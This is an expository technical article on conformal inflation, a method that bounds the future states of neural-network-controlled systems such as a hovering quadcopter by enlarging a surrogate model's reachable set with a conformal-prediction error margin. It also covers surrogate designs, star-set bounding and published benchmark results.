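# Conformal inflation of learned surrogate reachable sets for neural control loops

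## The problem and the method in outline

Conformal inflation is a statistical method for bounding the future states of a physical system that a neural network steers. An engineer simulates the system many times, trains a second, simpler model to predict the simulated trajectories, and computes the set of all trajectories that this model can predict from the possible starting states. Because the model makes errors, the engineer enlarges the set by a margin. The engineer calculates the margin from the model's errors on simulations not used in training, using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to bound the next one. A new trajectory then lies inside the enlarged set with at least the probability the engineer chose beforehand, such as 95% or 99.99%.

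The method belongs to reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can reach, usually to check that the system is safe. If none of the states a vehicle can reach in the next five seconds is a collision, the vehicle is safe for that time.

### A quadcopter and its flowpipe

A neural control loop consists of a physical system and the neural network that controls it. At each step, the controller receives the current state and outputs a command, the system moves to its next state under that command, and the new state goes back to the controller. One example is a quadcopter that has to hover at a set elevation. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) took this loop from an existing set of benchmarks as a test case, and *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under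 Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) returned to it.

The quadcopter's state has n = 12 dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation (roll, pitch and yaw angles) and rotation rates. Each position and velocity component starts anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, while the angles and rotation rates start at zero. Gaussian noise then disturbs all twelve components to represent uncertainty about the measurements, the motion and the model. In the 2024 experiments, Hashemi and colleagues divide each five-second run into K = 100 time steps of 0.05 seconds. The states at these steps form a trajectory of nK = 1,200 numbers that follow from the initial state.

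The reachable set at a given time contains every state the loop can be in at that time when it starts in a given set of initial states. For the quadcopter at step 40, it is a region in twelve dimensions, and its projection onto the vertical axis is the range of heights the craft can have after two seconds. The reachable sets of all time steps up to the horizon K form the flowpipe, which is a set of trajectories in nK dimensions. An engineer can use the flowpipe to check any requirement on the states within the horizon, for instance that the craft never sinks below some height.

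Noise complicates this definition. A Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so the noisy quadcopter can in principle reach any state, and no bounded region contains all of its trajectories. The useful problem is to find, for a given failure probability ε, a region that contains a new trajectory with probability at least 1−ε. The region must also be small to be useful, because the whole space would meet that condition. Most of the research on the method concerns the region's size.

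### Why guaranteed bounds grow loose and need equations

Older tools for reachability analysis are designed to give guaranteed results, usually for systems without noise or with bounded noise. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole flowpipe and some unreachable states. The tool starts from the set of initial states, applies the equations of motion to the entire set for one step, encloses the result in a shape that it can store, such as a box, and repeats. Each enclosure adds unreachable states, and the next step carries them forward. For example, if a square with sides of length 1 turns by 45 degrees at every step and the tool can store only upright squares, the first enclosure has sides of about 1.41. The next step turns this larger square, so the second enclosure has sides of 2. After eight steps the enclosure has sides of 16, although the true set has made one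 full turn and is the original square again. Real tools use better shapes, and many controlled systems pull their trajectories together, which works against the growth. But over a long horizon the surplus can still become much larger than the true set, and a neural controller adds to it, because the tool must also enclose every output that the network can produce over the current set.

This procedure also requires the system's equations. A simulator takes one state and returns the next, but a box contains infinitely many states, and bounding where they all go takes a formula. The quadcopter has such a formula. Its equation for vertical acceleration, for example, combines gravity, the cosines of the roll and pitch angles, products of velocities and rotation rates, and the thrust command. Many industrial systems have no formula, or none that the tools can handle. Hashemi and colleagues list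 look-up tables, learned components and proprietary black-box functions as the obstacles. Even with a complete model, the computation can be infeasible. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues point out in *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification* that reachability is undecidable in general for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, and that the over-approximating algorithms require so much computation that they are mostly used at design time.

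Simulated trajectories are still available in all these cases. Conformal inflation uses them to train a surrogate, a model that predicts the loop's future states from its initial state, and computes reachable sets for the surrogate instead of the real system. The surrogate is usually a neural network whose formula is known because the engineer trained it, so the set computation doesn't need equations of the physical system. In the quadcopter experiments, those equations were used only to generate trajectories. Set computation is still loose when applied to the surrogate. On a seven-dimensional benchmark with 200 time steps, Hashemi and colleagues chose the faster and looser of their two algorithms for bounding the surrogate because the horizon was long.

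### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction deals with the surrogate's remaining errors. Shafer and Vovk developed the technique, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in control engineering. In split conformal prediction, the version relevant here, the engineer divides the data into a set for training the predictor and a calibration set used only to measure its errors. Each calibration example yields a nonconformity score, a single number that is large when the prediction is poor. For a predictor of one quantity, the score can be the distance between the predicted and true values.

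The division is necessary because training fits the predictor to its own examples, so its errors on them tend to be smaller than its errors on new ones. Full conformal prediction, a variant, avoids the division but requires training a new predictor for every candidate value of the unknown output, which is infeasible for a neural network with hundreds of outputs.

The method is valid if the calibration examples and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. A weaker condition, exchangeability, also suffices, meaning that the joint distribution of the examples stays the same under any reordering. For example, balls drawn from an urn without replacement are not independent, since each draw changes what is left in the urn, but they are exchangeable because every order of the same balls is equally likely.

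Suppose there are L calibration scores and one new, unseen score, and all L+1 are ranked from smallest to largest. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so if no two scores are equal, it has rank p or lower with probability p/(L+1). It has rank p or lower exactly when at most p−1 calibration scores lie below it, which means that it does not exceed the p-th smallest calibration score. That calibration score, which can be found without knowing the new score, therefore bounds the new score with probability p/(L+1). The smallest p for which this probability is at least 1−ε is p = ⌈(L+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The calibration score of that rank is the calibrated quantile. Ties between scores can only raise the probability that the bound holds.

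With 19 calibration scores and a coverage level of 95%, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the calibrated quantile is the largest score. Suppose each score is a surrogate's largest height error on one of 19 held-out flights, and the largest score is 6.3 centimetres. The surrogate's height error on a twentieth flight exceeds 6.3 centimetres only if that flight has the largest error of the twenty, which has a one in twenty chance of happening. With 18 scores, the formula still gives rank 19, but there is no nineteenth score, so the only valid bound is infinity.

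The "+1" in the formula matters in small samples. With 20 scores and a 95% target, the formula gives 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to rank 20. A new score falls at or below the twentieth smallest score with probability 20/21, or 95.2%. Without the "+1", the rank would be 20 × 0.95 = 19, and the probability would be 19/21, or 90.5%, which is below the target.

This reasoning does not depend on the quality of the predictor or the shape of the error distribution. A poor predictor produces large scores, a large calibrated quantile and a wide bound, but the bound still holds with probability 1−ε. This probability is marginal coverage, which averages over both the new example and the draw of the calibration set. If an engineer calibrates once and keeps the result, the bound may cover somewhat more or less than 1−ε of future cases, by an amount that tends to shrink as L grows.

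### Whole trajectories as samples

States within one trajectory are not independent. A quadcopter that drifts to the left at step 30 will very probably still be to the left at step 31, so counting the 100 steps of a flight as 100 samples would greatly overstate the evidence. Both papers avoid this problem by treating each entire trajectory as one sample, a single point in a high-dimensional space. If each run starts from a fresh random draw of the initial state and has its own noise, these points are independent and identically distributed, even if the steps within each trajectory are dependent. The 2023 quadcopter test used 40,000 calibration trajectories of 50 steps each, so L in the rank formula is 40,000 rather than two million, the number of recorded states.

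Treating trajectories this way also means the method need not assume, as much of control theory does, that the next state depends only on the present one. A loop whose behaviour depends on its longer history still yields exchangeable trajectories. Exchangeability depends instead on how the runs are sampled. It fails if the engineer cuts one long flight into overlapping pieces and counts them as separate runs, or if the calibration runs start near the edge of the initial set, where trouble seems likely, while later flights start anywhere in it.

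### The procedure

In full, the method has seven steps.

1. Sample trajectories. Draw initial states at random from the set of initial states, for instance uniformly, and run the loop or its simulator for K steps from each.
2. Split the trajectories into a training set and a calibration set of L trajectories.
3. Train the surrogate on the training set, so that it takes an initial state and returns a predicted trajectory of nK numbers.
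4. Compute the surrogate flowpipe, a set that contains every trajectory the surrogate predicts from the set of initial states.
5. Score the calibration trajectories. Run the surrogate from the initial state of each, take the prediction errors (the differences between the real and the predicted trajectory, one for each state component and time step), and reduce them to one nonconformity score.
6. Sort the L scores and take the one of rank ⌈(L+1)(1−ε)⌉ as the calibrated quantile.
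7. Enlarge the surrogate flowpipe by the error margin, which is the set of all prediction errors whose score is at most the calibrated quantile. The result is the inflated region.

A real trajectory is the surrogate's prediction plus an error. The prediction always lies in the surrogate flowpipe and the error lies in the margin with probability at least 1−ε, so the inflated region contains a new trajectory with at least that probability. Step 4 is a deterministic geometric computation on a known network, and it must cover every initial state in the set. Steps 5 and 6 are statistics on a finite sample and require no set computations. They don't depend on step 4, nor does it depend on them, so an engineer can do either part first.

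Step 5 follows the 2024 paper. The 2023 version used a separate quantile for each of the nK errors, which requires many more calibration trajectories for the same coverage level.

The split in step 2 has to apply to every decision about the surrogate, not only to fitting its weights. If an engineer trains ten surrogates, compares their calibrated quantiles and keeps the best, the engineer has used the calibration set to choose the model. The calibration scores are then no longer exchangeable with the score of a new trajectory, and the chosen surrogate may have scored best partly by chance. Comparing the surrogates on a third batch of trajectories avoids this.

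Training takes most of the computing time. For the quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues report 273 seconds to generate the calibration trajectories and 2 hours 25 minutes to train a surrogate with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The conformal step then took about two and a half seconds for failure probabilities ε between 0.02 and 0.10, and computing and enlarging the surrogate flowpipe took about seven. They used the same trained surrogate for all these values of ε, so changing ε took only seconds.

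### Where the method came from

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) first combined a surrogate with a conformal margin in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, where they applied it to the robustness of a trajectory, a simpler object than a flowpipe. They wanted to verify whether a system meets a requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. In one of their examples, the requirement is that a quantity x stays below 0.5 at all times from 0 to 10. Robustness is a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and grows with the room to spare. In this example, it is the smallest value of 0.5 − x over the period.

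Their surrogate predicts this one number from the system's parameters, such as its starting position and speed. Half of the simulations train the surrogate, and the other half supply its absolute prediction errors, from which the conformal rule picks a bound d. An optimiser then finds the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions over the parameter region. The interval from the lowest minus d to the highest plus d contains the robustness of a new run with probability at least 1−ε. These are steps 4 to 7 of the later procedure, in one dimension. The algorithm classifies the region as safe if the whole interval is positive and unsafe if the whole interval is negative. If the interval contains zero, the algorithm splits the region into smaller ones and tries again. For a textbook problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, it classified 88.72% of the starting region as safe and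 the remaining 11.28% as unsafe at the 95% level.

Fan and colleagues also claimed that the approach can potentially deliver the required probability with any number of samples, since a surrogate built from scarce data just gets a wider interval. This is true only above a minimum number of samples, because the rank argument needs at least 19 held-out scores at 95%. Their results for a blood-glucose simulator list only 10 simulations per region, so the argument does not support those entries as it does the others. A later journal version, *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* by Qin, Xia and colleagues, kept the method and compared its intervals with those from risk estimation.

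An interval on robustness covers only one requirement, so a new requirement needs new robustness values and a new surrogate. The interval also does not show where the system goes. In 2023 Hashemi and colleagues, including Qin and Deshmukh from the earlier work, predicted the whole trajectory instead of a single number and bounded it with a flowpipe instead of an interval. They warned against training a separate surrogate for each state variable, because doing so discards the correlations between the variables and makes the region too large. In 2024 three of the four authors merged the errors into one score per trajectory, trained the surrogate to reduce that score's quantile, and added a correction for systems that behave differently in use than in simulation.

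Two papers from 2026 follow the same order of steps. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* replaces the neural surrogate with a linear model and scores each calibration trajectory by its largest scaled error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* combines conformal bounds on a learned dynamics model's trajectories with α,β-CROWN, a tool that bounds a neural network's outputs over a set of inputs.

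## What the surrogate predicts

A surrogate predicts the next K states from an initial state, and engineers have built it in several ways. The choice of design affects both parts of the inflated region, the error margin and the surrogate flowpipe. The error margin depends on how much the surrogate's early errors carry over into later predictions. The size of the flowpipe depends on how many nonlinear functions lie between the initial state and a predicted one, because a tool that bounds the surrogate usually adds some overapproximation at each function.

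### One time step, repeated

In the 2023 paper, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network g to predict only the next state from the current one. To predict a trajectory, they apply g to the initial state s₀, then repeatedly to its own output until step K. They preferred this form because a network that predicts all K steps directly can be difficult to train when the dynamics are nonlinear. A one-step network can be small. The one they trained for the quadcopter has twelve inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons and twelve outputs, for a total of 1,352 weights and biases. Training examples are plentiful too, because every pair of consecutive states in a trajectory provides one.

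Its weakness is that errors compound. Suppose there is no noise. The real loop moves from sₖ to sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ), while the surrogate moves from its predicted state ŝₖ to ŝₖ₊₁ = g(ŝₖ). The prediction error at step k+1 is then

sₖ₊₁ − ŝₖ₊₁ = [f(sₖ) − g(sₖ)] + [g(sₖ) − g(ŝₖ)].

The first bracket is the new mistake that g makes at this step, and the second is what g makes of the error already present. If new mistakes never exceed a size η, and g never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor Λ, the error after K steps is at most

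η(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λᴷ⁻¹).

The factor Λ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If each step adds an error of up to 1 millimetre and Λ = 1.05, the bound on the accumulated error is 21 centimetres after 50 steps and 2.6 metres after 100. With Λ = 0.9, it stays below 1 centimetre over any horizon. These are worst cases, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Compounding does the most harm in loops whose trajectories spread apart, whereas a controller that holds a quadcopter at one height tends to draw trajectories together.

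Errors can also grow because g is trained on real states but, from the second step onwards, receives its own predictions as inputs. Once these predictions drift away from the training states, nothing keeps the new errors small.

Repeating the network also makes the surrogate deep. Fifty copies of a network with three hidden layers form a chain of 150 hidden layers, and the 200-step benchmark in the same paper has 600. Any tool that bounds the surrogate flowpipe has to work through the whole chain.

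### The whole trajectory at once

In 2024 Hashemi and colleagues replaced repeated one-step prediction with a network that takes the n numbers of the initial state and returns all nK numbers of the trajectory in one pass. Because no prediction serves as an input to another, a mistake at step 10 doesn't affect the prediction for step 11. The current state also doesn't have to determine the next one, as it does for the one-step network.

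The whole-trajectory network removes the error growth that comes from feeding predictions back in, but its errors can still grow over time for other reasons. In a noisy loop, disturbances add up over successive steps, and a surrogate that receives only the initial state cannot predict them. Late states may also depend on the initial state in a more complicated way than early ones, which makes them harder to fit.

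This surrogate needs a large network. Hashemi and colleagues use two or three hidden layers whose widths increase from n towards nK. For a two-dimensional system with 50 time steps, the layers have 2, 20, 50, 90 and 100 neurons, and training on 100,000 trajectories took 41 minutes. The quadcopter, with 12 dimensions and 100 time steps, needs 1,200 outputs, and they judged it impractical to train a network that size directly.

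They therefore trained the network on every second time step only, which leaves 600 outputs, and filled in the other steps by interpolation. A fixed matrix W with 1,200 rows and 600 columns does this. If the interpolation is linear, a row for a trained step contains a single 1, and a row for a step halfway between two trained ones contains two entries of ½. The last layer of the trained network computes Mh + b from the values h of the last hidden layer, and multiplying by W gives

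W(Mh + b) = (WM)h + Wb,

which is again a single linear layer, now with 1,200 outputs. The interpolation thus becomes part of the network without adding a nonlinear function or a trainable weight. The finished network has layers of 12, 200, 400 and 1,200 neurons, although for the 99.99% flowpipe Hashemi and colleagues list a first hidden layer of 20 neurons instead of 200. In the wider version training has to find 323,600 weights and biases, where a full-size last layer would bring the number to 564,200.

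Interpolation works well when the predicted trajectories are smooth, and Hashemi and colleagues say the quadcopter's are. The trained steps are 0.1 seconds apart. If the quadcopter accelerates at 2 metres per second squared between them, linear interpolation misplaces it by 2.5 millimetres at the midpoint. A sudden jump between two trained steps would cause a much larger error. The guarantee holds in either case, because calibration compares the predictions at all 100 time steps, including the interpolated ones, with the real trajectory. Poor interpolation makes the region larger, like any other surrogate error.

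### A small network for each segment

Even with interpolation, a whole-trajectory network grows with the horizon. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) divides the K time steps into N consecutive segments and trains a separate network to predict each segment from the initial state s₀. Because no network takes another's prediction as input, errors do not compound from one segment to the next, and the networks can be trained in parallel. If each network instead started from the last predicted state of the previous segment, errors would compound again, though N times instead of K times.

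In all three of their experiments, each segment is a single time step. For the hovering quadcopter with 100 steps, the surrogate consists of 100 networks, each with twelve inputs, one hidden layer of 24 neurons and twelve outputs. Each network has 612 weights and biases, for a total of 61,200, about a fifth of the number in the wider single network. The 2023 paper warned against training a separate surrogate for each state variable, but these networks split the trajectory by time, and each predicts all twelve state variables together.

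Training took 39.6 seconds per network on average, with 18 processor workers in parallel. At that speed, training 100 networks one after another would take 66 minutes, compared with the 124 minutes that the 2024 paper reports for a single network on the same task. The papers may have used different computers, so these times are only roughly comparable. More importantly, the outputs of a network with one small hidden layer are easy to bound. Hashemi and colleagues computed the exact set of outputs in 1.43 seconds on average, whereas the larger network had required an over-approximation.

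Their second task shows what the approach makes possible. A quadcopter has to reach several goals in sequence, and the simulation records its state 1,000 times per second for five seconds. The flowpipe covers steps 500 to 5,000, and a single network for this range would need about 54,000 outputs. Hashemi and colleagues trained a network for every tenth step, 451 in all, and interpolated the rest with the formula

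F₁₀ᵢ₊ⱼ = (1 − j/10) F₁₀ᵢ + (j/10) F₁₀₍ᵢ₊₁₎,

where F₁₀ᵢ is the trained network for step 10i and j runs from 1 to 10. The prediction for step 503, for example, is 70% of the prediction for step 500 plus 30% of the one for step 510. This mixture is itself a network, with the 48 hidden neurons of its two parents side by side, so the same tools can bound it. The 451 trained networks yield 4,501.

The third task models a car's powertrain with 27 state dimensions over 4,000 time steps, so the surrogate predicts 108,000 numbers per trajectory. It uses 400 trained networks, each with 54 hidden neurons and an average training time of 40.6 seconds, and interpolation expands these to 4,000. The powertrain is a hybrid system, meaning that it switches between modes with different equations, in this case three. Trajectories can bend sharply at a switch, where a straight line between trained steps fits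 worst, but the trained steps are only 5 milliseconds apart, which limits the error.

These results do not show how well such small networks model unstable loops. A network for a late time step must represent the loop's combined effect on the initial state up to that step, and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons can do this only if that effect is fairly simple. The 2024 paper tested its larger surrogate on the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of an unstable system, but the 2025 experiments do not include this oscillator.

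### Linear steps in a lifted space

In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) return to predicting one step at a time, but make the steps linear. Their method, ScaRe-Kro, uses the idea from Koopman theory that a nonlinear system can become linear if one adds suitable quantities to its state. For example, a system with two variables, x and y, whose next values are 0.9x and 0.5y + x², is nonlinear because of the square. If we add w = x² as a third variable, its next value is (0.9x)² = 0.81w, and the next value of y is 0.5y + w, so all three variables follow linear rules. Most systems would need infinitely many extra variables for an exact description, so in practice engineers use a limited number and accept an error.

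In ScaRe-Kro a neural network, the encoder φ, computes the lifted state z from the physical state, and a second network, the decoder ψ, converts it back. Between them the dynamics are linear, with a command uₖ at each step:

z₀ = φ(s₀), zₖ₊₁ = Azₖ + Buₖ, ŝₖ = ψ(zₖ).

Training fits φ, ψ and the matrices A and B together. One part of the loss penalises differences between a state and its reconstruction after encoding and decoding. Another penalises multi-step prediction errors in both the lifted and original spaces. For a quadcopter with a twelve-dimensional state, the lifted state has 24 dimensions, and the encoder and decoder each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

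The other surrogates imitate a loop whose controller already exists, whereas Nath and colleagues design the controller from the surrogate. A planner supplies a reference trajectory, for instance a path around an obstacle, and the controller has to follow it. Let rₖ be the lifted reference state at step k. The command is

uₖ = vₖ − Gₖ(zₖ − rₖ),

where vₖ is the command that best moves the linear model along the reference, and the matrix Gₖ corrects deviations. A standard method for linear systems, the linear quadratic regulator, supplies Gₖ. On the real system the controller measures the state and encodes it with φ, so it contains a neural network and the result is a neural control loop.

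Substituting the command into the linear dynamics gives

zₖ₊₁ = (A − BGₖ)zₖ + B(vₖ + Gₖrₖ).

For a given reference the last term is a known vector. Each step therefore multiplies the lifted state by a known matrix and adds a known vector, and any number of such steps collapses into one step of the same kind. The predicted state at step k is

ŝₖ = ψ(Mₖφ(s₀) + mₖ)

for some matrix Mₖ and vector mₖ. Only two nonlinear functions, the encoder and the decoder, lie between the initial state and any prediction. In an ordinary loop with nonlinear dynamics and a nonlinear controller, a tool has to bound both at every step, or 2K functions by step K. At 200 steps that is 400 functions instead of two. The decoder does run once for every time step, but its output never goes into the next step, so its surplus does not accumulate.

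Prediction errors can still compound because the linear model makes a small mistake at each step and carries it forward. The corrections Gₖ counteract this by pulling trajectories back towards the reference. Accuracy also depends heavily on the encoder. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Nath and colleagues compared their network with a fixed lifting that uses products of up to three state variables. Predictions with the fixed lifting diverged by the eighth time step, while those with the network followed the robot through three complete hops. For a quadcopter, they also report a smaller region than a whole-trajectory surrogate gives.

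### One calibration for many references

A new reference normally changes the loop's behaviour and so requires a new calibration. Nath and colleagues avoid recalibrating by treating the reference as part of the random draw. They sample many references from the planner, pick a random initial state near the start of each, and simulate the real loop and the surrogate from there. Each pair of a reference and an initial state yields one score. Since the pairs are independent draws from one distribution, their scores are exchangeable with the score of a new reference from the same planner. The engineer therefore calibrates once in advance, and for each new reference computes only the surrogate flowpipe and enlarges it by the stored error margin.

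This saves most of the computation time when simulation is slow. When Nath and colleagues calibrated separately for one reference of the hopping robot, the conformal step took 10.6 of the 11.0 seconds. For a simulated swimming robot with 28 dimensions, it took 20.8 of the 21.4 seconds.

The shared margin must cover errors on every kind of path the planner produces, so it is usually wider than a margin for one path. For the twelve-dimensional quadcopter, sharing the margin raised the average logarithm of the region's volume from −42.95 to −35.28. If these are natural logarithms, the region became about 1.9 times as wide in a typical dimension. For a simpler planar quadcopter, the same calculation gives a factor of almost 15. Whether reuse is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much the references differ and how well the surrogate handles all of them.

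### Networks that return a set

All these surrogates predict a single trajectory, and a separate tool has to compute the set of trajectories they can predict. A network can also predict a set directly. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a Transformer to predict a set of possible outputs for each time step, using each predicted set as input for the next prediction. The paper applies this to linear systems with unknown matrices, not to neural control loops, and assumes that only the system's noisy inputs and outputs are available, not its state.

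Zhang and colleagues turned to a network because the guaranteed method for this problem is very loose. Without access to the state, that method has to predict the next output from a window of past inputs and outputs. For a five-dimensional system with one input and one output, this takes eleven variables instead of six, and the set of models that fit the noisy data is correspondingly larger. The network is trained on guaranteed sets that have been tightened using information, available only during training, about which outputs the system cannot reach.

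This form of surrogate needs no separate set computation, but it loses the guarantee that computation provides. A tool that bounds an ordinary surrogate proves that the surrogate flowpipe contains every predicted trajectory. There is no such proof that a set returned by a Transformer is large enough, and errors can compound, as in a one-step network, because each set depends on the one before. The coverage guarantee comes entirely from calibration, which uses a score suited to sets instead of points.

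### Why calibration accepts all of them

Conformal prediction works with any of these surrogates because it uses only the scores. The surrogate can contain one network or 4,000, and it can interpolate or decode, as long as one fixed procedure scores every trajectory. Hashemi and colleagues made this point in 2023 about their repeated network, which is still one fixed function from an initial state to a predicted trajectory.

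The engineer has to fix the surrogate and every constant in the procedure, such as the interpolation weights and the error-scaling factors, before calibration. *PCA-DDReach* derives its scaling factors from errors on the training trajectories, so it needs a fresh calibration set. Nath and colleagues set aside a third batch of trajectories for the same purpose.

After retraining the encoder in ScaRe-Kro, an engineer has to simulate new calibration trajectories, because the encoder is also part of the controller and changing it changes how the real system moves. In the other methods, the engineer can score a new surrogate on the old trajectories, provided those trajectories weren't used to train or select it.

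### Keeping the surrogate easy to bound

Calibration works with any fixed surrogate, but the set computation is much more effective on some than on others. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues added a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant during training, because the bounds can become too wide to be useful if the constant is not limited.

The Lipschitz constant affects the bounds because later layers can amplify the excess width that a tool adds to the enclosure at earlier layers. If the enclosure after the first layer is too wide by 0.01, and the remaining layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to 100, the output enclosure can be too wide by as much as 1. With a factor of 5, the excess is at most 0.05. Two networks with the same average prediction error can therefore have surrogate flowpipes of very different sizes. A network may fit the training trajectories closely and still change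 steeply between them, and the tool must cover every initial state, not only those in the data.

Too strong a penalty can enlarge the error margin. In the extreme, it would force the Lipschitz constant to zero, and the surrogate would predict the same trajectory from every initial state. The surrogate flowpipe would be that one trajectory and need no bounding, but the error margin would have to cover the entire spread of the real trajectories. This tradeoff is unavoidable in loops whose trajectories diverge. In the 2024 test of the Van der Pol oscillator, the initial states fill a square with sides of only 0.005, but the instability drives their trajectories apart. A surrogate that follows them has to stretch distances about as much as the system does, and a penalty that prevents this only moves the excess from the surrogate flowpipe into the margin.

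## Computing the surrogate's reachable set and adding the margin

The surrogate flowpipe has to cover the whole initial set, so Hashemi and colleagues chose a type of network whose flowpipe a tool can compute exactly or enclose closely. The network's only nonlinear function is the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the network piecewise linear, so the initial set divides into regions, and within each region the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Other nonlinear functions are possible, but Hashemi and colleagues expect them to give looser flowpipes. They compute the flowpipe with NNV, a neural network verification toolbox that represents sets as star sets.

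### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a condition P on m coefficients. It contains every point

c + μ₁v₁ + … + μₘvₘ

whose coefficients μ₁, …, μₘ satisfy P. For ReLU networks, P is a list of linear inequalities. The square with corners at (±1, ±1), for example, has its centre at the origin, the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the condition that both coefficients lie between −1 and 1.

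A star set passes through a linear layer with no loss of accuracy. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b, the new star set has centre Wc + b, basis vectors Wv₁, …, Wvₘ and the same condition P. A square that turns 45 degrees at every step grew sixteenfold in eight steps when a tool stored only upright squares. As a star set, it keeps its size because only its basis vectors turn.

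The tool applies the ReLU one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input is positive over the whole set, the ReLU changes nothing. If the input is negative over the whole set, the ReLU sets that coordinate to zero. If the input takes both signs, the exact method splits the star set in two. One part gets the extra inequality that the input is at least zero and is otherwise unchanged. The other part gets the opposite inequality, and the tool sets the coordinate to zero. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes this method step by step. The union of the parts is exactly the set of the layer's outputs, but each split can double the number of parts, so N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ parts.

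The approximate method keeps a single star set. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The ReLU's graph over this range has two straight segments, and the tool replaces them with the triangle they span. The output h can then take any value that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Each such neuron adds one coefficient and these three inequalities to the star set, as *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) explains for image networks. The triangle contains points that the network cannot produce, so the result is an over-approximation. NNV also has a faster but looser variant with adjustable relaxation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes that this relaxed set always contains the approximate set, which contains the exact set.

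A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. Let its output be

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output is zero for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then stays there, so its true range is 0 to 0.5. The exact method finds this range with three star sets, one for each straight piece of the function. The fourth combination of signs would require x to be both below 0 and above 0.5, so the tool discards it.

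In the approximate method, the first neuron's output can be as high as (x + 1)/2 and the second's as high as (x + 1)/4. At x = 0.5, the triangles allow outputs of 0.75 and 0, which give y = 0.75. At x = 0, they allow 0 and 0.25, which give y = −0.25. The computed range is therefore −0.25 to 0.75, twice as wide as the true one. A tool that stored only an interval for each neuron would get −0.5 to 1, because it would ignore that both neurons depend on the same x.

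### Splitting the initial set

The engineer can reduce the surplus by splitting the initial set into parts and computing a flowpipe for each. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. For negative x, both neurons return zero. For positive x, the first neuron returns its input unchanged, and only the second needs a triangle, which is smaller than before. The approximate method then gives exactly 0 to 0.5.

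Splitting helps because fewer neurons change sign within a smaller set, and the ones that still change sign have narrower ranges. It speeds up the exact method, and the parts can run on separate processors. But the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of dimensions split. The quadcopter's initial set varies in only six of its twelve dimensions, so halving each of those six gives 64 parts. Halving all 27 dimensions of the powertrain would give about 134 million. The powertrain's large initial set also ruled out the exact method, so Hashemi and colleagues used the approximate one, which took 0.064 seconds per network on average. They note that the approximation loses much less accuracy on such small networks than on large ones.

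Tools of the CROWN family bound a network with linear functions instead of storing sets. For each neuron, they choose one straight line above the ReLU and one below it, then combine these lines through the layers to bound the output between two linear functions of the network's input. In the example above, flat lower lines give a range of −0.5 to 1, while the best choice of slopes gives −0.25 to 0.75, the same range as the approximate star set. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes and can also split individual neurons into their two cases. It also accepts other nonlinear functions, such as tanh.

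*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* checks safety by sampling initial states, adding the margin to the states predicted from each, and counting how many samples stay safe. A second statistical bound extends the result to the initial states outside the sample. The checks can use α,β-CROWN, and they avoid the surplus from propagating a large set because they don't need a flowpipe for the whole initial set. However, the second bound lowers the guaranteed probability of safety. With the experiments' 2,000 samples and 90% coverage level, the formula gives at most 83%, even if every sample passes. The formula also assumes that the conformal bound holds for each fixed initial state, which marginal coverage does not guarantee.

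### The experiments of 2023

In 2023 Hashemi and colleagues tested star sets with a conformal margin on three systems, using their repeated one-step surrogate for all three. The first is a cruise control system with a leading car and a following car, each with a position, a velocity and one internal state. The leader's starting position varies over 20 metres and the follower's over one metre, and Gaussian noise disturbs all six state variables. The second system is the hovering quadcopter, run here for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The third, Laub-Loomis, is a standard benchmark of seven differential equations from biochemistry. It has no controller, and they added no noise so that they could compare their result with that of a tool whose results are guaranteed.

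The run times for a failure probability of ε = 0.01 were as follows.

| System | Dimensions and steps | Calibration trajectories | Star-set method | Training | Conformal step | Flowpipe and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 × 50 | 40,000 | exact | 2 h | 2.9 s | 9.8 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 × 50 | 40,000 | exact | 2 h 25 min | 3.6 s | 7.4 s |
| Laub-Loomis | 7 × 200 | 160,000 | approximate | 2 h 30 min | 91.9 s | 93.0 s |

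The exact method finished in seconds on the repeated quadcopter network, although the network's 3,000 ReLU neurons could in theory split the reachable set into 2³⁰⁰⁰ parts. Presumably few of these neurons change sign over so small an initial set. For Laub-Loomis, the time for the flowpipe and margin varied between about 50 and 94 seconds across ten values of ε, with no pattern. The surrogate flowpipe doesn't depend on ε, so the variation probably comes from the computer.

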